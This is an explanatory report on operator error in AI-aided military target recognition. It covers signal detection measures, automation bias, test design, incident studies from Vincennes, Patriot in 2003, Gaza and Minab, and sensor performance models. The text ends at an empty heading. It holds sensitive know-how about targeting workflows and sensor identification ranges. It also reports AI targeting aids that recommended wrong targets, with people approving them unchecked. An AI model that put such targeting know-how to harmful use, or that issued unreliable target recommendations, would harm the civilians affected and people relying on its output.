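# Operator error in AI-supported military target recognition, and the test standards it calls for

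## What the aid does, what the operator does, and where errors enter

In aided target recognition, software (the aid) searches the output of a camera, radar or sonar for likely military targets and marks or names them, while a person (the operator) decides what each object is. The software function by itself is called automatic target recognition. Armed forces want such aids because their sensors collect more than people can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. People also tire. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," said Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in a public demonstration described in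 DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

A test has to score the operator and the aid as a pair, because the result depends on the software, the person and what the person does with the advice. Suppose a manufacturer shows that its aid labels 95 of 100 tanks correctly. Operators might catch the five mistakes or accept them. They might also overrule the aid on some of the 95, or stop searching the parts of the picture where the aid has drawn nothing. The manufacturer's figure therefore doesn't measure how often a unit using the aid will be right about tanks.

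### One vehicle, from image to decision

In the US military, drone video of a vehicle parked at the edge of a wood may well pass through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to have algorithms find and track objects in surveillance footage. A computer-vision model scans the video and puts a yellow box and a label on the vehicle. An analyst validates or corrects the label, and a few mouse clicks turn the box into a "detection" in a workflow. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the vehicle. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. People used to carry detections by hand across eight or nine separate systems, Stanley said. Those transfers took time, but some of them probably also led a second person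 to look at the vehicle, and a tester should ask what has replaced that check.

The US Army's night-vision laboratory has standard terms for how much an observer knows about a vehicle at each point. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) revised them for city fighting. Detection means deciding that an object or place may be of military interest and therefore looking closer, for instance by zooming in or switching sensors. It implies nothing more, and a run of false alarms typically comes before a real detection. Recognition means telling what category of thing it is, such as a tank or a personnel carrier. Identification means telling the model, such as a T-80 or an M1A2. The Army scheme also has a step called classification, between detection and recognition, for coarse distinctions such as tracked or wheeled. Each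 level requires more visible detail than the one before, so an operator can be sure that a vehicle is a tank without knowing which model it is.

Knowing a tank's type does not always establish whose it is. The Army's definitions from around 1992 counted allegiance as part of identification. The 2005 revision removed it and included a warning that none of its levels confirms which side a vehicle or person belongs to. The military still uses "identification" for both type and side, so testers who report identification accuracy have to state which one they scored. People are harder to classify than vehicles. In Self and colleagues' examples, an observer must tell a rifle from a rake or shovel, and a handgun from a grenade or a mobile phone. They write that deciding whether someone is a combatant does not fit these levels at all. The observer has to weigh several cues together with knowledge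 of the situation, and then apply the rules of engagement before deciding whether to shoot.

### Aids that point, name and recommend

Some aids only show the operator where to look. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) describes an Army experiment in which soldiers wearing virtual-reality headsets saw a yellow box or a soft glow around a figure walking towards their checkpoint. The highlighting did not show whether the figure was friend or enemy, which the soldiers had to work out from the camouflage pattern. The designers also gave each civilian a one-in-three chance of being highlighted, to imitate a fallible aid. The boxes and glows made no clear difference to how often the soldiers confused friend with enemy, which is roughly what one would expect, since an aid that only draws attention to a figure doesn't help identify it.

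Other aids classify objects for the operator. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, sought one for a gun mount that operators fire by remote control. Responses to its solicitation, *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, were due in May 2026. The aid is to detect, classify and track small drones, and later vehicles and people, and to help the operator tell threats from non-threats. The solicitation specifies the detection range (about 600 metres) and the speed of the drones. One line requires a human in the loop, but DIU sets no figure for how often that human must be right.

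Aids that recommend also propose what to do about the object. The British Army's Asgard network uses AI to identify and prioritise targets and then suggests weapons for destroying them (Rozouvan, *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*). POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives an example in which the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is near a suspected tank, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. A tester would want to know at what point somebody confirmed that it was an enemy tank, and from what evidence. By the time the screen shows a list of weapons, the operator is deciding how to strike and can easily treat the object's identity as settled.

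Maven does all three, and it is the most widely used aid on the public record. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened it to every command, including reserves, in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO bought its own version in March 2025 (*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, NCIA, 2025). Not all of these users judge targets; Marines, for example, also file situation reports through Maven. But Maven still serves its original function. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), a US Army article about a V Corps exercise, calls it a "digital spotter" that flags enemy vehicles and equipment in surveillance video.

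Closer to the front line, the public record shows mostly prototypes. The British Army tried Asgard in Estonia in May 2025. Aided target recognition on a squad's small drones had "not yet been fielded" in August 2025, according to the US Army programme lead quoted in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025). A sergeant who had tried it liked that it circled and tracked people as they moved, and liked it more "if you can choose which one to nominate".

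The scale of use makes operator error worth measuring. Stanley credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war in Iran, around 340 a day. That figure counts strikes in which the software played some part. It does not show how many began with a label that a person then checked, or how many of those labels were right. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its most striking evidence comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, where a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS compares the cells' output and headcount but gives no count of misidentified objects. The comparison also means that each person in the smaller cell was responsible for roughly a hundred times as much output, including any mistakes.

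### Where the operator can go wrong

In the earlier example of the vehicle by the wood, the operator can introduce an error, or let one through, in at least six places.

- The operator never looks at it. Strong visual cues pull attention towards whatever they mark, and the 2022 Army study cites earlier work, much of it from radiology, in which people missed unmarked targets or stopped searching too soon, especially when targets were rare.
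- The operator looks and misperceives. A tracked excavator under branches can pass for a tank, and this would happen without any aid.
- The operator misreads the aid, taking a box that means "something is here" to mean "hostile", or a score for how tank-like the object is to be the probability that it is an enemy tank.
- The aid labels the excavator a tank, and the operator accepts the label.
- The aid correctly labels a tank, and the operator overrules it.
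- The operator reports with misplaced confidence. "Confirmed T-80" goes up to a commander who cannot see that the operator was guessing between two models. The reverse happens too, when a hesitant report buries a correct identification.

Several of these errors produce the same wrong answer. If the operator mistakes an excavator for a tank, evaluators cannot tell from the final report alone whether the cause was bad eyesight or misplaced trust in the aid, and the remedies differ. A useful test therefore records what the aid showed, where the operator looked, what the operator answered and how sure the operator was.

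Discarding data can also hide errors. The researchers in the Army experiment tracked eye movements and dropped trials in which the soldier never glanced at the approaching figure or took more than five seconds to do so. They also dropped some whole blocks of poor data, and together these exclusions removed 12 percent of trials. They wanted to screen out equipment faults and drowsy participants, which is reasonable when comparing two styles of highlighting. But a test of a system for the field should count cases in which a drowsy operator never looks at the target.

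### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Two proportions measure how well an operator distinguishes targets from non-targets. The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the operator calls targets. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-targets that the operator calls targets. Neither means much alone, since an operator can reach a hit rate of 100 percent by calling everything a target.

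Signal detection theory turns the pair into two more informative numbers. The idea is that every object leaves the operator with some impression of how target-like it is. Impressions of non-targets scatter around a low average and impressions of targets around a higher one, in two bell curves of the same width. The operator says "target" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

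d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A criterion of zero means the operator has no bias toward either answer, a negative criterion means a bias toward saying "target", and a positive criterion means a bias against saying it.

Now compare two crews, each examining 1,000 objects of which 100 are real targets (a base rate of 10 percent).

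| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 2.05 + 0.52 = 2.58 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.76 |
| Targets missed, of 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Non-targets called targets, of 900 | 90 | 270 |

The two crews are equally good at telling targets from non-targets, but Crew B calls objects targets more readily. It misses very few targets but raises three times as many false alarms, so only 27 percent of the objects it calls targets are targets, compared with 50 percent for Crew A. Which crew is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Crew B might be preferable on a ship under missile attack, but not at a checkpoint on a road full of civilians. Because the crews differ only in when they call something a target, instructions and rules about that decision might narrow the gap, while training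 in vehicle recognition would do little.

Percentage correct, the score people tend to use first, obscures these differences. Crew A gets 90 percent right whatever the base rate. Crew B gets 73 percent right here, but if 900 of the 1,000 objects were targets, it would get 95 percent right and look like the better crew, even though its habits and its ability to tell targets from other objects had not changed.

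In the Army experiment, 40 soldiers also leaned towards answering "enemy", misjudging 15 percent of the enemies and 31 percent of the friends. Treating "enemy" as "target" gives H = 0.85 and F = 0.31, so d′ is about 1.5 and the criterion is about −0.27, a moderate lean. These values are rough because the rates pool different people and three levels of camouflage clarity, and at the hardest level the soldiers were wrong half the time. On the clearest camouflage the lean reversed, and soldiers made more errors on enemies than on friends. A criterion measured on one set of images may therefore not carry over to another.

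The aid also has a criterion, the score above which it draws a box. DIU asks for an aid that minimises false positives. For an aid of given sensitivity, that means raising the criterion, which leaves more real targets without a box. An operator who has learned to look only at boxes will miss those targets.

A hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 makes z infinite, so testers usually add half a case to the counts before computing z. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. In a free search through video, the non-targets can't be counted, so F has no denominator and testers count false alarms per hour or per area instead.

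### Relying on the aid too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output from the system, as when the aid labels an excavator a tank and the operator passes the label on. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when the aid draws no box around a real tank and the operator moves to the next frame. Diagnosing either form requires a comparison with the same operators' results on similar images without the aid (the unaided baseline). An operator who misses an unboxed tank may have missed it because it was well hidden, and only the baseline can show whether the missing box made misses more likely.

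The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of software advice that would have improved the decision. Kahn and colleagues treat bias against automation as a source of harm in its own right, using a naval air-defence system as their case. A single rejected label is weak evidence of aversion. If an aid has been wrong on half of its images at dusk, an operator is sensible to doubt it at dusk, even when it happens to be right. Operators show aversion when they repeatedly overrule the aid in conditions where it outperforms them.

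A commander wants calibrated reliance, meaning that the operator follows the aid where it is dependable and checks or overrules it where it is not. An overall acceptance rate that matches the aid's accuracy is no evidence of this. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 target-or-not decisions, and an operator accepts its advice 90 times, but at random. On average, the operator accepts 81 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, rejects 9 correct answers and corrects one mistake. The pair is right 82 times, which is worse than the aid alone. If the operator instead overruled the aid on exactly the ten decisions it got wrong, the pair would be right all 100 times.

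Real operators fall somewhere between these extremes, and their position depends partly on things outside their control. Kahn and colleagues list the person's experience and self-confidence, the way the system fails and presents its information, and the organisation's rules, with stress and fatigue acting on all of them. The way the system fails may well limit how accurate any operator can be. If the aid's wrong labels look exactly like its right ones, and the image is too poor for the operator to judge unaided, then even a careful operator can't tell the ten wrong answers from the ninety right ones.

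## Which failures a test must catch: lessons from incidents

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the about 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the climbing Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. The case is unusually useful to a tester because the ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radars, computers and displays, recorded the radar tracks and most of what the console operators did. So Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare what the operators reported with the data in front of them.

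The tapes show a normal flight. The aircraft left Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and climbed steadily inside its air corridor, reaching about 380 knots. It sent one identification code, in a mode that any aircraft can use. Meanwhile, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

The identification supervisor announced an F-14 after seeing, only once, a military code that the ship's intelligence linked with Iranian F-14s. The code had probably come from a different aircraft. His device picked up signals only from a patch of sky that he had to move by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military plane parked there. Another operator then tagged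 the track "F-14" on the large shared screens, and the tag stayed although the code never appeared again.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who relayed track information to the ship's commanders began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the console directly in front of him, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The shared screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain, who was watching the boats, would have had to look elsewhere to notice the mistake. One officer called out that this might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

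Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that a captain relying on its data alone might not have fired. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a story unconsciously bend new information to fit it. The inquiry found no negligence, and the Secretary of Defense had an administrative censure withdrawn. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either error had been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have faced an "unidentified assumed hostile" that flew straight at them and did not answer warnings.

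Kahn and colleagues later wrote that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, and that the crew failed to recognise this. The Navy's investigation supports the climb but not the identification. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. People made the identification, and they got it wrong. The system gave the crew correct measurements, which they misread or didn't look at, but no correct identification for them to reject. *Vincennes* is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

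Two operators on the frigate USS *Sides*, some 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft climb and took it for a routine airline flight, and their captain judged it no threat. The comparison is rough because the aircraft was not heading for *Sides*, so the frigate's crew had an easier decision.

The cruiser's crew had not faced this problem in training. In an exercise off the Philippines that May, they had to pick 17 attacking aircraft out of other traffic, and did so mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted code that identifies friendly forces. A crew can do well in such an exercise by treating everything without the code as hostile, but airliners don't have the code either. Ships also got little practice with airliners in the Gulf itself. In the month before the shootdown, the US force there issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military planes and 2 to airliners.

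Fogarty recommended that live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners, with civil codes, close to simulated hostile targets. A test built on the incident would add a simultaneous surface battle and one stray military code that then disappears. It would also need recordings, because operators interviewed afterward could misremember what they saw. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with the first official account, which had the plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. One operator remembered 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreck fell.

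### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, according to a U.S. Army statement, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but hurt no one.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the software here misclassified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, but in some of the incidents the battery was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, as Kahn and colleagues recount. In those cases the operator made an error of commission. One researcher they quote described operators who were "nominally in control" but had ceded that control to the machine.

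The Army had prepared Patriot operators mainly for missile attacks, but in the war they faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing, which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of other aircraft. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, in a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks.

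Those numbers show how rare targets can spoil an excellent system. Patriot engaged all nine missiles. If every friendly flight counts as one non-target, its false-alarm rate was 2 in 41,000, or 0.005 percent. With half a case added to each count, d′ comes to about 5.5, far above the 2.6 of the two crews in the earlier example. And yet two of the eleven things it fired at were friendly, which matches the 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported and that the Army's air-defence commander found unacceptable. (The calculation is crude, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.)

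A trial with 200 friendly flights would have had roughly a 1 percent chance of producing even one such error. Testers therefore have to plant these errors by labeling some friendly aircraft as missiles, and include enough ordinary traffic that the operator doesn't expect a false label.

The planted cases should include a failure of the friend-or-foe equipment too. The Board found that Mode IV performed "very poorly" in Iraq and had done so in many training exercises before the war. It was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so a test in which the operator can always call someone with better information would overstate the system's performance.

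The Board's remedy was more operator involvement, supported by new displays, software and training. That support matters most, because somebody had already approved at least one of these shots, and a second approval step alone would have given that person no new reason to refuse. In the preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley's study of Patriot's automation, Paul Scharre notes that the US military can draw on decades of such experience as it adopts more autonomous systems.

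### Reports of rubber-stamping in Gaza

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, is about whether people checked its output at all. According to the magazine *+972*, Lavender marked people as suspected Hamas members for bombing. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the magazine's report that early in the Gaza war, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military rejected this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that analysts must examine each target independently.

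Outsiders can't settle this without records of what the reviewers saw, how long they took and what they rejected. Even the approval rate would prove little. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer approves 90 and one who doesn't check approves all 100. But a reviewer who rejects ten may have rejected the wrong ten, and in a war often nobody finds out whether that happened.

Because testers know the correct answers, they can place wrong recommendations among right ones, run them at the pace of real operations and log which evidence the reviewer opens before approving. For a system like Lavender, the test files need intelligence that would give a careful reviewer grounds to disagree, because even a close look at a man's picture doesn't reveal whether he belongs to an armed group. If the files contain no such intelligence, a missed error reflects a flaw in the files rather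 than in the reviewer's work.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 dead in all and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

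As of late October, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry, and the role of AI remained unresolved. The Pentagon opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, but delayed a review of the intelligence, CNN reported (as relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

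Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's investigation found the military had relied on outdated data, satellite images and the Maven Smart System. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the Bloomberg article as saying that officials involved in the unreleased review also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. That headline overstates the case, since AI is one of several causes listed. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not show what the person knew.

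If the reporting is correct, Minab was mainly a failure of data. An analyst could describe an old image accurately and still approve a strike on a school. Catching the error required noticing the image's age or asking for a new one. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

A test can include sites whose use has changed since their files were last updated, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and provide a current image only on request. The score would be the number of operators who ask for the image. If hardly any do, testers should find out whether the operators didn't think to ask, had no time, or had nobody to ask, since better eyesight would not fix any of these problems.

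### The Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that this belief rested on an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the mistake. Keating writes that one of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war".

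Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which seems premature because the public account doesn't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The software may have invented the cargo, accurately summarised a bad source, or given a hedged answer that the analyst turned into a firm one. Only some of these would be automation bias, and each would need a different fix.

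Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. Testers can check for this failure by giving an analyst a written assessment in which one important claim has no source or cites one that doesn't support it. They would look at whether the analyst traces the claim and what the analyst reports to the commander. An analyst who has doubts but sends up a confident report would also fail.

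### Separating recognition errors from other failures

For any of these incidents, it is useful to ask whether a competent operator with the same screen and the same few minutes could have got it right. In the *Vincennes* case, such an operator could have avoided only one of the two mistakes, because the console showed that the aircraft was climbing but not that it was an airliner.

Procedure had made that second problem worse. Standing instructions told crews to label every track coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered this changed afterwards. The ships had one radio for civil frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour. Their warnings addressed an "unknown aircraft", so a pilot who heard one might not have realised it was for him. These problems would have remained even if the crew had had perfect recognition skills.

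Pressure from above instead changes how much evidence an operator wants before calling something a target. Orders in the Gulf read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. In signal detection terms, such pressure shifts the criterion towards "target" without changing sensitivity. A test that tells operators to be as accurate as possible will therefore measure a criterion that they won't use in the field. During the test, operators need the real rules of engagement and a realistic intelligence briefing.

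When an operator fails, testers can run a matching scenario with one thing changed. They might supply a fresh image, remove the wrong label, allow five more minutes or relax the orders. If the answer is then correct, the change suggests the cause. Testers should show the altered version to different operators or disguise it for the same ones, because operators who have already misidentified an airliner are likely to recognize it the second time.

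### Why approval is not the same as control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Patriot is good evidence for this, because a person approved the shot and the approval added no control over the decision.

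US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had shared the targets evenly and worked around the clock, each person could have spent almost half an hour on each target. A single commander approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each, with no breaks. These figures are not estimates of what happened, because planners had presumably vetted many of the targets beforehand. But they show why a tester should find out how many decisions pass through the slowest point and run the test at that rate.

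Kahn (2025) goes further in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that adding a person can make things worse. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18, because the computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The example is a limited guide to targeting, because a catapult launch is much the same every time and the Navy knows how well the computer performs it, which is hardly true of deciding what a building in a foreign town is used for. But it suggests that a test should measure what the human check contributes. If operators catch few of the aid's errors and overturn many of its correct answers, their review makes the results worse.

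The incidents call for at least these test conditions:

| Failure | Where it appeared | Test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Operators misreport correct data | *Vincennes*: a climbing aircraft reported as descending | An airliner-like track during a simultaneous fight, with displays and voice reports recorded |
| One stray signal fixes a wrong label | *Vincennes*: the F-14 tag | A military code that appears once and never returns; count who rechecks the label |
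| Colleagues repeat an error without checking | *Vincennes*: the captain's adviser | A team member who gives a false report while the display is correct |
| The operator approves the aid's wrong classification | Patriot | Friendly aircraft with a missile's label among heavy ordinary traffic, some with failed friend-or-foe equipment |
| Approval becomes routine | Lavender, as reported and disputed | Seeded errors at operational pace, with a log of the evidence opened |
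| The data are out of date | Minab, as reported | Sites whose use has changed, with current images only on request |
| A confident report lacks support | The Chinese ship, cause unknown | A key claim with a missing or contradictory source; check what reaches the commander |
| Orders or warnings lower the evidence required | *Vincennes* | Matched tracks under neutral and operational instructions; compare the criterion |
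| Decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them | The concern raised at the 2026 hearing | A realistic queue at the slowest approval point, compared with a slower one |

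## Measuring operators without the aid, and how much they differ

Testers need to measure how well operators identify vehicles without the aid to know whether the aid helps or hurts them. If operators identify 80 percent of vehicles correctly with the aid, it has helped those who would have identified 65 percent alone and hurt those who would have identified 90 percent.

An Army experiment shows a good way to measure operators without the aid. Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019), in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, had 18 soldiers search a simulated infrared view for the one person holding a rifle among many unarmed people. In a sixth of the 144 trials, the soldiers had no help. In the rest, a marker pointed at the target, either exactly or with an error of one to four degrees. Each block of 18 trials contained three unaided trials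 and three at each level of marker accuracy, in random order, so practice and fatigue affected the unaided trials about as much as the others. If the soldiers had done all the unaided trials first, any effect of the marker would have been mixed up with the effect of practice.

Armies measured unaided observers long before they had aids, mostly to judge cameras. That work produced the standard curves for how well people recognise vehicles at a distance, and testers will find them in almost any sensor specification.

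### Johnson's criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, of the US Army's Night Vision Equipment Branch, linked what people can make out through an imager to the finest pattern of dark and light bars they can see through it. One dark and one light bar make a line pair, or cycle. Johnson worked out how many of the finest visible line pairs fit across a target when observers had a 50 percent chance of performing a given task. He found that detection took 1.0 ± 0.25 line pairs, recognition 4.0 ± 0.8 and identification 6.4 ± 1.5.

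*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that nobody at first expected anyone outside the branch to use these numbers. They spread because people needed a simple rule. The rule is rough. In 24 infrared tests from a 1998 compilation cited in the same history, the figure for detection ranged from 0.75 to 4.1 line pairs. The tests differed in clutter, range, time of day and much else.

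The low figure for detection, one line pair, also applies only when the observer can tolerate a run of false alarms. When observers find a target after the usual false alarms, experimenters credit them with having detected it in the wide view, before they zoomed in.

### The Targeting Task Performance metric

Johnson's method depends entirely on the finest bars that observers can see. Two imagers with the same limit get the same score even if one of them shows all the coarser detail much more clearly, and digital sharpening that would help a soldier makes no difference to the calculation. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, describe the Army's replacement. It adds up, over every level of detail, how far the target's contrast exceeds what the observer needs:

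TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

Here ξ is the fineness of the detail in cycles per milliradian, C is the target's contrast as it reaches the imager, and CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast an observer can see through the imager at that fineness. The integral covers the values of ξ at which C is above CTF(ξ). The square root keeps very strong contrast from counting too much.

A larger or closer target puts more usable detail in front of the observer. If √A is the square root of the target's visible area in metres and R is the range in kilometres, then

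V = √A × TTP / R

P = (V/V50)^E / [1 + (V/V50)^E], with E = 1.51 + 0.24 (V/V50)

P is the probability of success, and V50 is the value of V at which observers succeed half the time, after correcting for lucky guesses. Sjaardema and colleagues give the same constants. The older curve for Johnson's line pairs has the same form but a different exponent, 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N50), where N is the number of line pairs. Confusing the two exponents can cause a large error. At twice the 50 percent value, the new exponent gives a success rate of 80 percent and the old one gives 94 percent.

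Researchers have to find V50 by experiment. It is about 2 for detecting a vehicle against an uncluttered thermal background, 14.5 for telling tanks, trucks and personnel carriers apart, and 23.3 for identifying twelve tracked vehicles. When the Army dropped three vehicles that resembled others in the set, V50 fell to 20.0 because the remaining nine were easier to tell apart. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs conclude that nobody can say how far away a soldier can identify a T-72 through a sensor without knowing what else it might be. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used the T-72, while Egypt, an American ally, owned both Soviet T-62s and American M60s. Telling a T-72 from a T-62 is much harder than telling it from an M60. An identification score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of vehicles, and aided and unaided trials need to use the same list.

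Vollmerhausen and Jacobs sketch a field test with six tracked vehicles that average 3 metres in size and a V50 of 20. If the air is perfectly clear and the imager's TTP value is 20 cycles per milliradian, V is 60 divided by the range in kilometres.

| Range | V/V50 | E | Model probability P | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.0 | 2.23 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 2 km | 1.5 | 1.87 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
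| 3 km | 1.0 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 km | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 km | 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The last column gives the score a tester would record. It includes the one-in-six chance of guessing right and assumes that observers make some mistakes even on excellent images, which caps the average at 0.9. The formula is P × (0.9 − 1/6) + 1/6. At very long range the score levels off at 17 percent, the rate for guessing alone, so a raw score of 35 percent at 6 km reflects less skill than it seems to. In real air, contrast also falls with distance, so performance would drop faster than in the table.

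### The soldiers behind the curves

The observers in these experiments were active-duty soldiers with experience of thermal imagers. The laboratory moved its equipment between Army bases to find enough of them. It trained them to identify the twelve vehicles, and all of them passed a preliminary test with a score of at least 95 percent. The soldiers then named the same vehicles in images that the researchers had blurred, covered with noise or reduced in contrast. Each condition had 24 images, two views of each vehicle. Each experiment used between 9 and 23 soldiers, with an average of 15.

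The researchers then averaged over soldiers and vehicles. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs illustrate this with three observers who each look at three vehicles and get three, two and one right. That makes six correct answers out of nine, which the experiment reports as 0.67. The average doesn't show that one observer made no mistakes and another made two, which a commander would want to know.

The Army's models also traditionally leave out errors that observers make even at close range. The average score of twenty observers at that range never rose above 90 percent, although some individuals scored 100. The Army researchers could not link the remaining errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation, and did not know whether soldiers make them in the field. Leaving them out is sensible for comparing sensors, and Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001), in *Target Acquisition Performance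 Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*, are clear that the model describes an "ensemble of observers". But anyone testing operators needs to count those errors.

The entrance test causes a similar problem. Untrained people find thermal images very hard to interpret, so the laboratory had good reason to admit only soldiers who knew the vehicles. Participants in the 2019 experiment also received thermal vehicle training during their week at the laboratory. But if a unit's ordinary operators would fail such a test, a baseline taken from recently trained operators will be too high. An operational test could still begin with a quiz on clear images, as long as the testers keep low scorers in the test and report their scores.

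### What NATO's agreements assume about the observer

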